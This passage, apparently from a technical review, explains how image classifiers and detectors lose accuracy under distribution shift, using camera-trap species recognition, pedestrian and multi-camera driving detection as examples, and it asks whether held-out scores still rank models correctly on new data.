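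To measure how much a shift lowers performance, *WILDS* trains a matched reference model where it can, as it did for wheat. For iWildCam, it instead compared one network's scores at familiar and new cameras. Because there are many cameras and they were assigned at random, the familiar and new ones should be about equally hard. But accuracy differed by nine points between the two groups of new cameras, so random assignment balanced difficulty only roughly. *WILDS* expects the 16-point gap in macro-F1 between familiar and new cameras to remain under a stricter comparison, but recommends running one.

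When the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions, *WILDS* compares the average score with the lowest score on any group. For the molecule dataset, it uses a random split as the comparison, as earlier research did.

*WILDS* included only datasets in which the shift clearly lowered the score, so these gaps don't show how common large losses are. The gaps were also hard to remove. Of three training methods designed to make a network less dependent on particular cameras, the best raised macro-F1 on iWildCam from 31.0% to 32.8%, and the other two lowered it.

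### Current models at new sites

Some recent models keep nearly all of their accuracy at new sites, while others are no better than chance. Alsini's review includes these results, each on the study's own measure:

| Model | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Six network designs, 36 locations (best result) | 95.6% | 68.7% |
| Classifier for 26 European classes | 97.3% | 93.6% |
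| Global classifier adapted to Australian rainforest | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| Detector and classifier moved from forest to heathland | 96% | 47% |
| Model of images and text moved from Africa to America | 84.8% | 16.2% |

The models in the second and third rows were trained on images from many locations, while the model in the fourth was trained on images from only one. Alsini concludes that the common factor among the successful models is variety in their training sites. The comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive, since the studies also differ in their animals, networks and measures.

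*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested four current models on the same images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 kinds of African animal. SpeciesNet, a global system from Google, has more than 2,000 labels. The other two are YOLO models, which find and name animals in a single step and were trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA.

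| Model | Found an animal | Named the species correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |

SpeciesNet scored low mostly because many of its correct labels were broader than a species. It named a species in only 57% of the images, and 93.6% of those names were right. In another 31.7% of the images, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. The YOLO models, by contrast, found no animal in about a quarter of the images.

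DeepFaune-SSA's results also show that a split by site can overstate performance on images from outside the collection. Its classifier had a macro-F1 of 99.1% on held-out sites from its own collection, while the whole system had a macro-F1 of 90.2% on the images from the three countries. The two figures are not fully comparable because the first leaves out the detector, but the detector missed only 1.6% of the animals, so most of the errors were misclassifications.

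Fergus searched for near-duplicates between the test images and the classifier's training images and found none. But MegaDetector was trained on millions of images from many projects, which may include images from some of the test cameras. The test also contained only pictures of animals that DeepFaune-SSA has labels for, so it couldn't measure how often the system reports an animal in an empty image or assigns one of its labels to an animal outside that set.

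To allow for repeated pictures, Fergus calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites. The Namibia data did not identify sites, so Fergus resampled whole bursts there. DeepFaune-SSA's interval, 89.4% to 90.8%, is about as wide as one would expect from 7,000 independent images, although the test had 27,678. SpeciesNet's interval, 50.3% to 55.7%, is about as wide as one would expect from 1,300.

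A model can appear to fail at new sites because its labels differ from the test's. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, compared a British version of DeepFaune with the original on photographs from a citizen-science project. Of the 21,640 candidate images, 1,039 were already in the British training archive, so Fergus removed every burst that contained one. The British model was right on 88.8% of the remaining images and the original on 56.5%. But the original has only one label for squirrels, while the test required red or grey. When Fergus scored both models on the original's broader labels, the original reached 91.4% and the British model 88.8%.

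An average over many cameras can also hide sites where a model does badly. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognizing species, at 546 cameras, giving it the list of species expected at each one. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

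Retraining a model on pictures from a new location can make it less accurate there. Jeon and colleagues list results for 20 cameras at which they retrained the model on all the pictures so far and tested it on the next period. Retraining lowered accuracy at all 20, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. A single camera records few species, some of them only a handful of times, and the animals and vegetation change between periods. Adjusting fewer of the model's parameters and giving rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%.

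### What field users are advised to test

Alsini advises ecologists to start from a model trained at many locations and to plan on labelling a few hundred local images to adapt it. Developers should report the model's score on held-out cameras alongside its score on cameras used in training. Some already warn users about the difference. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, cautions that the detector's high scores do not show how well it would work at a new site, with a new camera or in another season.

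The test should also include animals that the model has no label for. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated identification in Colombia, points out that a classifier may label such an animal as the most similar one on its list unless it can return "unknown". This matters most in surveys meant to find out which species live at a site.

Alsini also recommends judging a model by the ecological estimate a project needs. One common estimate is occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives. Suppose the camera at each site takes 1,000 pictures of other animals in a season, and the classifier has an independent 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a leopard. The chance of at least one such mistake at a site is 99.3%, so an ecologist who accepted a single picture as proof would record leopards at nearly every site.

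Methods that require repeated detections are less sensitive to model errors. Alsini describes a comparison across 1,227 cameras in which occupancy estimates from MegaDetector and SpeciesNet differed from those based on expert labels by an average of 0.03 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that very rare and easily confused species remain a problem.

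In another study in the review, a classifier correctly labelled 82% to 96% of images of three desert species, but occupancy estimates from fully automatic labelling ranged from 33% too low to 166% too high. When the software only removed empty frames and people identified the animals, the estimates matched those from double human review, with 97.7% less labour.

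## Driving perception with other cameras and in other cities

A driving system has to locate and classify the cars and people around it, so it uses an object detector, which marks each object it finds with a box, a label and a confidence score. Detectors that combine images from several cameras place three-dimensional boxes on a map of the car's surroundings.

The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, a program sorts the detections by confidence and counts each as correct if it lies close enough to a real object. It then goes down the list and averages the precision over all levels of recall. mAP is the mean of these averages across the classes.

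A driving perception model's score can change with both the car and the place. A different camera lens or mounting height changes how large an object looks and where it appears in the picture. Cities differ in how crowded their streets are, fog hides distant objects, and darkness makes pictures noisy.

### Pedestrian detectors in other cities

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tests pedestrian detectors on driving datasets other than the one they were trained on. The Caltech dataset has ten hours of video from Los Angeles, with only 1,273 different people. CityPersons has 2,975 training images from 27 cities in and around Germany, with 19,238 people.

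The study reports the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. The main figure covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

| Detector | Designed for | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained there | Caltech, trained on CityPersons |
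|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | Pedestrians | 8.8% | 41.4% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP | Pedestrians | 11.0% | 43.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | Any object | 11.2% | 36.5% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Any object | 16.4% | 40.8% | 9.7% | 11.8% |

BGCNet did best when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and Cascade R-CNN did best when they came from different ones. Both use the same underlying network, so the network cannot explain the reversal. Hasan and colleagues blame the designs of specialised detectors such as BGCNet, which include settings tuned to popular benchmarks.

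Their most direct test of this explanation gave mixed results. They compared an older Faster R-CNN with and without adaptations for pedestrians. When the models were trained on CityPersons, the adaptations cut the miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but raised it on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%, as the explanation predicts. When the models were trained on Caltech, the adaptations lowered the miss rate on both datasets.

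Caltech is also easier than CityPersons, so a detector trained on CityPersons can miss fewer pedestrians on Caltech and still do worse there than one trained on Caltech. Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons missed 11.2% of pedestrians on CityPersons and 8.8% on Caltech, but the same detector trained on Caltech missed only 6.2% there. By this comparison, training on CityPersons instead of Caltech raised the miss rate on Caltech by 2.6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and 6.1 for BGCNet.

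A third dataset, EuroCity Persons, covers 31 cities in 12 European countries. In *Pedestrian Detection*, a longer version of the study, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) note that it closely resembles CityPersons in camera position, resolution and region. They conclude that detectors do badly on a new dataset even when it differs little from the one they were trained on. The results for Cascade R-CNN support this in only one direction. When trained on CityPersons, it missed 17.4% of pedestrians in EuroCity Persons, compared with 6.9% when trained on EuroCity Persons itself. But when trained on EuroCity Persons, it missed 10.9% of pedestrians in CityPersons, slightly fewer than the 11.2% it missed when trained on CityPersons. EuroCity Persons has about ten times as many people, which may have made up for the change of dataset.

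Hasan and colleagues also trained Cascade R-CNN on broader collections. CrowdHuman has 15,000 web images with an average of 23 people each, and Wider Pedestrian has 90,000 images from streets and surveillance cameras.

| Training data | Caltech | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training images | 6.2% | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| CrowdHuman | 3.4% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
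| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5% | 9.7% | not applicable |

The broader collections were better training data than a dataset's own images for Caltech, but worse for the two European datasets. Training on a broad collection first and then on driving images gave the best results. Merging CrowdHuman, Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons into one training set was less effective, with a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons.

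### More missed pedestrians behind a better score

The gains from broader data did not reach every pedestrian. These are Cascade R-CNN's miss rates on Caltech after training on two different datasets:

| Pedestrians | Trained on CityPersons | Trained on CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|
| Headline group | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| Small (50 to 75 pixels tall) | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Mostly hidden (20% to 65% visible) | 28.8% | 32.3% |

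The headline miss rate fell by more than half, but misses rose among people who were small in the image or mostly hidden. The headline rate excludes mostly hidden people, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked van.

An average over classes can hide the same problem. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and 9,500 of 10,000 cars, and an updated version finds 880 pedestrians and 9,700 cars. Average recall across the two classes is 92.5% both times. The update misses 200 fewer cars but 20 more pedestrians, a 20% increase in missed pedestrians. The update is worse if missing a pedestrian is more than ten times as bad as missing a car.

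mAP has no such weights. It also combines recall with precision, so fewer false alarms can offset more misses. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a review of detection across datasets, make the general point that missing a critical object can cost far more than a small change in average accuracy. Pedestrians are often among the weaker classes to begin with. In the supplement to *CoIn3D* (2026), a detector trained and tested on the driving dataset nuScenes has an mAP of 0.255 over three classes, with 0.385 for cars and 0.205 for pedestrians. If the pedestrian score fell to 0.145 and the car score rose to 0.455, the mAP would rise slightly.

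The miss rate per image differs from the collision rate because a car photographs the same person many times as it approaches, and it may also carry radar or laser sensors. But misses in successive frames are not independent, because a person hidden in one frame is often still hidden in the next.

### How cameras affect the estimate of distance

A detector can estimate an object's distance from its size in the image and from where it meets the road, but both cues depend on the camera. At the same image width, changing from a 65-degree lens to a 90-degree one shrinks objects near the centre of the picture to 64% of their former width. A car 20 metres away then appears the same size as a car 31 metres away did in the training images.

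On flat ground, a point seen at an angle *θ* below the horizon is at this distance from the camera:

distance = camera height / tan *θ*

A car whose tyres appear three degrees below the horizon is 29 metres from a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, but only 19 metres from one mounted at 1 metre. Many detectors receive the camera's measurements as input, but if those never change during training, the detector is unlikely to learn how to use them.

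*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023) reports that a model that produces a top-down map of a car's surroundings scored 17% lower when the cameras were tilted by 10 degrees.

### Nine camera arrangements in a simulator

Car makers cannot mount cameras in the same places on a sports car and a truck. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects perception, using nine simulated camera arrangements, or rigs. The rigs have four to ten cameras and fit vehicles from sports cars to a fire engine and a heavy truck. Five more rigs are variants of the first, each differing only in the position, direction, field of view or number of its cameras.

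The team recorded the movements of all traffic in a driving simulator once, then replayed the same scenes for every rig. They trained four detectors on each of the nine rigs and tested every trained model on all nine. The result for each detector is a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each training rig and a column for each test rig. Each cell contains the relative gap:

relative gap = (own-rig score − other-rig score) / own-rig score

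An earlier test with two rigs provides numbers for the formula. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated an SUV's cameras and a small car's, which were 50 centimetres lower and closer together. A detector called PETR, trained on the SUV's images, had an mAP of 46.8% with the SUV's cameras and 14.9% with the small car's:

(46.8 − 14.9) / 46.8 = 0.68

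PETR lost 68% of its score. BEVFormer, which gathers image features at fixed points on a map around the car, lost 20%, falling from 63.3% to 50.8%.

The formula does not separate the effect of unfamiliar cameras from the effect of a harder view. PETR trained on the small car's images scored 43.6% with that car's cameras, so about 3 of the 32 points lost come from a harder view, in which objects hide one another more often, and the other 29 come from the change of rig. In the nine-rig benchmark, detectors scored low even on the rig they were trained on, averaging between 0.09 and 0.16 depending on the detector. At a score of 0.15, a loss of 0.03 is a relative gap of 20%.

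Changes in field of view reduced performance the most, causing three of the four detectors to fail almost completely. PETR and the fourth detector, Fast-BEV, also did very badly on the rigs for the fire engine and the truck.

Bader and colleagues nevertheless name camera position as the main cause of the losses. Their measure of the distance between two rigs pairs up the cameras and adds weighted differences in position, direction and field of view, plus a penalty if the rigs have different numbers of cameras. Position received the largest weight, but the size of a weight depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees, for example, would multiply the weight for field of view by about 57.

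A more informative test is to remove one component at a time and see how well the measure still ranks the losses. The full measure ranked them fairly well for three detectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 on rigs it had not been fitted to. For two of the three, removing field of view lowered the correlation by about 0.4, and removing position hardly changed it. For the third, PETR, position mattered most. So which camera feature matters most depends partly on the detector, and position is not the main one in general.

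Training on several rigs did not solve the problem. The team trained one detector on a mixture of six rigs, with no more images in total than for a single rig. On the other three rigs, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture improved the average result but did not beat the best transfers from a single rig. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* that simply merging real datasets sharply lowered the accuracy of camera-based detectors.

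### Simulated streets and real ones

Two datasets recorded on real roads by different cars usually differ in their streets, weather, traffic and labelling rules as well as their cameras. A simulator can change the cameras while holding those other factors constant, and it can supply the exact position of every object. Bader and colleagues' comparison is still not perfectly controlled, because they count only the objects that a rig's cameras can see, and these differ slightly between rigs.

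The simulation leaves out lens distortion, differences in colour and brightness between cameras, and hardware faults. A simulator also draws its cars and people from a limited stock of 3D models, so it cannot test a detector on the variety found in a real city. The size of a loss measured in simulation may therefore differ on real roads.

Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, tested transfer between two real datasets, nuScenes and Waymo. They merged several kinds of vehicle into one class to make the labels agree better. The detector, BEVDepth, had these mAP scores:

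| Training images | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.475 | 0.040 |
| Waymo | 0.032 | 0.552 |
| nuScenes, with camera correction | not reported | 0.381 |
| Waymo, with camera correction | 0.349 | not reported |

The detector trained on nuScenes was almost useless on Waymo without the correction. Harder images cannot be the reason, because the detector trained on Waymo did better on Waymo than the nuScenes detector did on nuScenes.

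The correction gives the network information about each camera's lens, height and direction. It also adds training pictures re-rendered as if from other cameras, but no Waymo images. It recovered 0.341 of the 0.512 points that separated the two detectors on Waymo, or about two thirds. Most of that gain came from adjusting for focal length, which determines how large objects look. The score was 0.041 with the re-rendered pictures alone and rose to 0.332 when the focal-length adjustment was added. The lens therefore seems to matter a great deal on real roads too. The remaining loss could come from the cities, the vehicles, the labels or camera differences that the correction handles badly.

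### Do the standard dataset pairs resemble deployment?

Researchers who try to make detectors work in new conditions usually test them on a standard pair of datasets. They train the detector on the first, often adapt it with unlabelled images from the second, and report mAP on the second. One common pair is Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the same pictures. Other pairs use computer-generated streets for training and real ones for testing, sometimes with cars as the only class.

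These pairs represent deployment poorly. The two datasets usually have the same list of classes, while a real street contains objects the detector has no label for. Adapting to the second dataset also requires having its images in advance, which is not the case when the weather changes suddenly. Foggy Cityscapes keeps the original camera and streets, so it cannot be used to measure how much performance drops with a new lens.

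Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the field has tuned its methods to the shift from synthetic to real images, and that the gains often fail to carry over to shifts between real datasets. Their review draws on published studies and on reasoning about how the methods work, but does not measure how often the gains disappear. They recommend testing on several kinds of shift, with datasets such as BDD100K, which mixes day and night, different weather, and city and highway driving.

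They also want researchers to report how a detector fails. A detector can lose mAP because it misses an object, gives it the wrong label or puts the box in the wrong place. In the two-rig simulation, Embacher and colleagues measured the position error of the objects PETR found. On images from the small car's cameras, the error averaged 0.74 metres after training on that car's images and 1.25 metres after training on the SUV's.

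## Whether held-out scores still rank models correctly

The earlier cases show that held-out scores are often poor predictors of how often a model will be right, but they can still help people choose between models. If every candidate's score is 30 points too high, the best model still scores highest. Recht and colleagues found that ResNet-152 ranked 21st among the ImageNet models they tested on both the old and the new images, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both, though each scored more than 11 points lower on the new images. But the order doesn't always hold. The pedestrian detector that did best on its own dataset did worse than a general-purpose one on other datasets.

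### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its held-out accuracy. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled, as explained below. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores on the shifted test set that the line accounts for.

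| Training images | New test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
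| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Networks stayed on the line when their size, settings, training time or number of training images from the same collection changed. So for most of these shifts, changes that raised the held-out score also raised the new one. The camera-trap networks trained from scratch fit their line much less closely.

### Difficulty and skill

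Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty *τ* and each classifier has a skill *s*. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is greater by one.

Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. We can picture the classifier as being right whenever *τ* plus some standard normal noise is less than *s*. That sum is itself normal, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² + 1, so:

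accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

The probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, reverses Φ. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near the ends. On this scale, accuracy is a straight-line function of skill. Two test sets, numbered 1 and 2, give two such equations for the same *s*, and eliminating *s* leaves:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *u* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *v*

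with *u* = √(*σ*₁² + 1) / √(*σ*₂² + 1) and *v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₂² + 1).

Now suppose the new images are harder on average but equally varied, so that *u* is 1, and let *v* be −0.5:

| Original accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | New accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40% | 20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 |

The two classifiers keep their order on the new test set, and the better one loses fewer points of accuracy. However, its error rate more than doubles, while the weaker one's rises by only half. The best and worst models on CIFAR-10.1 differed in the same way.

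Since *u* is a ratio of two positive numbers, the line always slopes upwards, so this model can never predict a reversed ranking. This limitation comes from describing each classifier by a single number, its skill. A network that relies on the animal differs in more than skill from one that relies on the background. Recht and colleagues say their model should not be taken as the true explanation.

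There is some evidence that models lose accuracy on shifted test sets because the images are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score based on a network's output. Shifted test sets had higher average scores, and their larger share of confusing images was a major source of the lost accuracy. But this score measures what is hard for networks, and they could find an image hard because they rely on a shortcut.

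Miller and colleagues derive the linear relationship from a different model, which doesn't assume a single skill. They treat two classes as clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and let the shift push the clouds in a random direction. That direction is nearly at right angles to the one any given classifier relies on, so the push hardly favours one classifier over another. The argument fails if the shift targets something that some classifiers use, as when a shortcut stops working, or if it changes the shape of the clouds. They tested this second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² was 0.93.

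Even a line that fits closely doesn't reliably rank models with similar accuracy. Suppose R² is 0.99 and the new accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. Models then typically fall 0.05 from the line, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model near 80%. If the line predicts a one-point lead and the two models deviate from it independently, the predicted leader scores lower about 30% of the time.

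### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on new images may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate the two qualities, they define effective robustness as the height of a model above the line:

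effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy the line predicts from the original score

A model that scores 90% on the original images should score 78% on the new ones, based on the line in the worked example. If it scores 82%, its effective robustness is 4 points.

Taori and colleagues scored 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Original accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet well, with an R² of 0.95, although the drop there is far larger than on ImageNetV2. A model's resistance to artificial noise and blur at best weakly predicted how it would do on unaltered photographs from new sources. Most training methods meant to make networks robust did not raise accuracy on such photographs above what original accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were some networks trained on much more data, which scored 1 to 2 points above the prediction. More data did not always help. Of two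 networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one scored 1.1 points above the prediction and the other 0.2 points below it.

A model can be above the line and still be a bad choice. If the model with 90% and 78% answered at random a third of the time, with 1,000 classes to guess from, its scores would fall to about 60% and 52%. The line predicts 40% for a model with 60%, so its effective robustness would be 12 points, even though it had become worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in new accuracy caused by a method, which here is −26 points. They found a real case among networks trained to resist images altered to fool them. On a test that used the worst frame from a short stretch of video, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the training had lowered their accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

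When scores on a new test set are plotted against scores on the original, models trained on broad web data often follow a different line from other models. Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10 images without training on any. Their scores on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets were closer together than those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, though still not equal. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from learning patterns specific to the training collection and part from harder images. CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, was slightly above the usual line. When the team then trained ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, both scores rose, but the networks moved onto the usual line. On iWildCam, by contrast, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on a different line from those trained from scratch.

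Two models with the same held-out score can therefore perform quite differently on other datasets if they learned from different data. Among the web-trained networks tested on household objects, the small SigLIP 2 was 0.2 points behind the small Perception Encoder on ImageNet but 3.8 points ahead on Dollar Street. *LOVM* (2023), a benchmark for choosing between vision-language models, notes that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every dataset, although the true order varies between datasets.

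### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, the collection behind the tissue-slide task in *WILDS*. Networks with 95% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained when the team averaged each network's scores over ten training runs, and varying the training images more heavily only reduced it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide are so alike that the test set contains few independent examples. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, replacing test images with altered copies of a few originals made the new scores much more erratic.

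Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on this collection, models with higher held-out accuracy can do worse at the new hospital. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks with ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the training images. With more passes, held-out accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The held-out scores covered a narrow range, so the team also trained last layers with a method that pushes each copy to rely on different features. With these added, accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point, then fell.

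Teney and colleagues saw inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. At least one of these is artificial, a set of bird pictures in which the link between bird and background is reversed in the test images. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they compared different network designs at the end of training, and different designs tend to learn similar features. When they plotted only their own fully trained networks on one chart, the decline disappeared. So the relation can be positive across designs even when it is negative within one training run. A team that keeps the version with the best held-out score, as is usual, may then miss the version that works best on other data.

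### How wrong labels can reverse the order

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorising wrong labels can do this kind of damage. Their proof is for a classifier that adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the total to choose a label. A few signal features determine the true label, and the shift changes only the many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label.

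A classifier that ignored the nuisance features would lose no accuracy under the shift. But a classifier cannot fit a mislabeled training image from the signal alone, so it gives some weight to nuisance features that happen to distinguish that image. The resulting errors may be small on held-out images, but in a new place, many nuisance features can move in a harmful direction together. Suppose an image has a total of +3, each nuisance feature the classifier uses has a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each one by 0.2 in the wrong direction, lowering the total by 0.02. With 100 such features, the total is +1 and the answer is still right, but with 200 it is −1 and the answer is wrong.

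The theorem gives a minimum probability of error that approaches 1 as the number of such features grows. It requires that their weights don't become too small, that the shift works against them on balance, and that the original totals aren't too large. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help, because it adds more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

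Sanyal and colleagues then tested real networks. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and tested the networks on new digits where that link was weaker. Networks with higher held-out accuracy were also more accurate on the new digits when few labels were wrong, but less accurate when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite images whose classes they had linked to regions, in a test of more than 400 networks with a label noise rate of 50%. It appeared only when labels were noisy, and only among networks that had fitted every noisy label. Among the others, the relation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels.

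A 50% noise rate is several times the share of wrong labels annotators have found in ImageNet's test set. These experiments show that a reversal can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does in ordinary datasets.

### Are benchmarks that show a line the wrong ones?

The linear relationship between held-out scores and scores on new test sets may be common because of the test sets researchers choose. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. If the new test set also shows cows on grass, the network keeps its advantage over other models and the ranking looks stable. Its reliance on the background would become visible only if the test set included cows on sand.

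*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which a shift in the data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. Under those conditions, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data no longer fall along a line. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues checked still show this line, so the researchers consider those benchmarks unsuitable for testing whether a model depends on shortcuts. They suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change the links between shortcuts and labels.

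This is a good reason not to treat the line as evidence that shortcuts are rare, but the benchmarks can still be useful for choosing a model. If a farm's cows stand on grass, a test set with cows on grass ranks models correctly for that farm. Picking only test sets without a line would also distort estimates of how often rankings fail.

The trend across a whole test set can also hide a group of images on which models with higher held-out scores do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches a new test set for such a group. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 networks on four collections to tell X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all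 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000.

Both figures can be true only if the better networks gained more than three times as many percentage points on the other 16,433 images as they lost on the selected ones. The share of X-rays without a finding was almost the same in the group as in the whole set, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the result. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the group, at 68% compared with 61%.

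A program that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed each group on networks not used in the search. Random groups of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that networks most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation. The groups ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 77% of the X-rays. At one camera trap, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures but not centred bobcats in daylight. A ranking that is right for the camera as a whole could mislead an ecologist who cares mainly about night-time animals.

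### Ranking designs instead of trained models

People choosing a network design to train on their own images need a benchmark that ranks designs correctly after retraining. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset of 1,000 classes that is the same size as ImageNet but has none of its classes. They chose web images by their captions, without human labelling, so many labels are wrong. A network could identify which of the two datasets an image came from 97% of the time.

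Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same limited amount of tuning for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order on both. Their relative improvements over AlexNet, the oldest design, were also nearly the same. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a good benchmark's main purpose is to rank models, and that it can do this without clean labels or accuracy figures that carry over to other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly consider ImageNet scores much better evidence of how models rank than of how accurate they are on other images.

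The nine designs span about a decade of large improvements, so their order is easier to reproduce than that of nine current rivals. Rankings agree less in other comparisons. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly generated designs from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects but tended to do badly on pictures of power lines.

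Even when models keep the same order, the gains may be too small to matter. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that, for designs newer than VGG (2014), an extra point on ImageNet brought less than 0.05 points on most of its datasets after retraining. A ten-point lead on ImageNet would therefore bring less than half a point on those datasets. The exceptions were a camera-trap dataset, at 0.11 points, and a set of protein images, at 0.29.

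### When to check the order on new images

A held-out ranking is a reasonable guide when the candidate models were trained on the same data, one leads by several points, and older models have kept their order under a similar shift. Miller and colleagues note that a collection that shows a line under one shift often shows one under related shifts. If a team has already scored several older models at a second site, it can look for a line there and use it to correct the forecast. On the line in the worked example, a new model that scores 85% on held-out images should score about 70% at that site.

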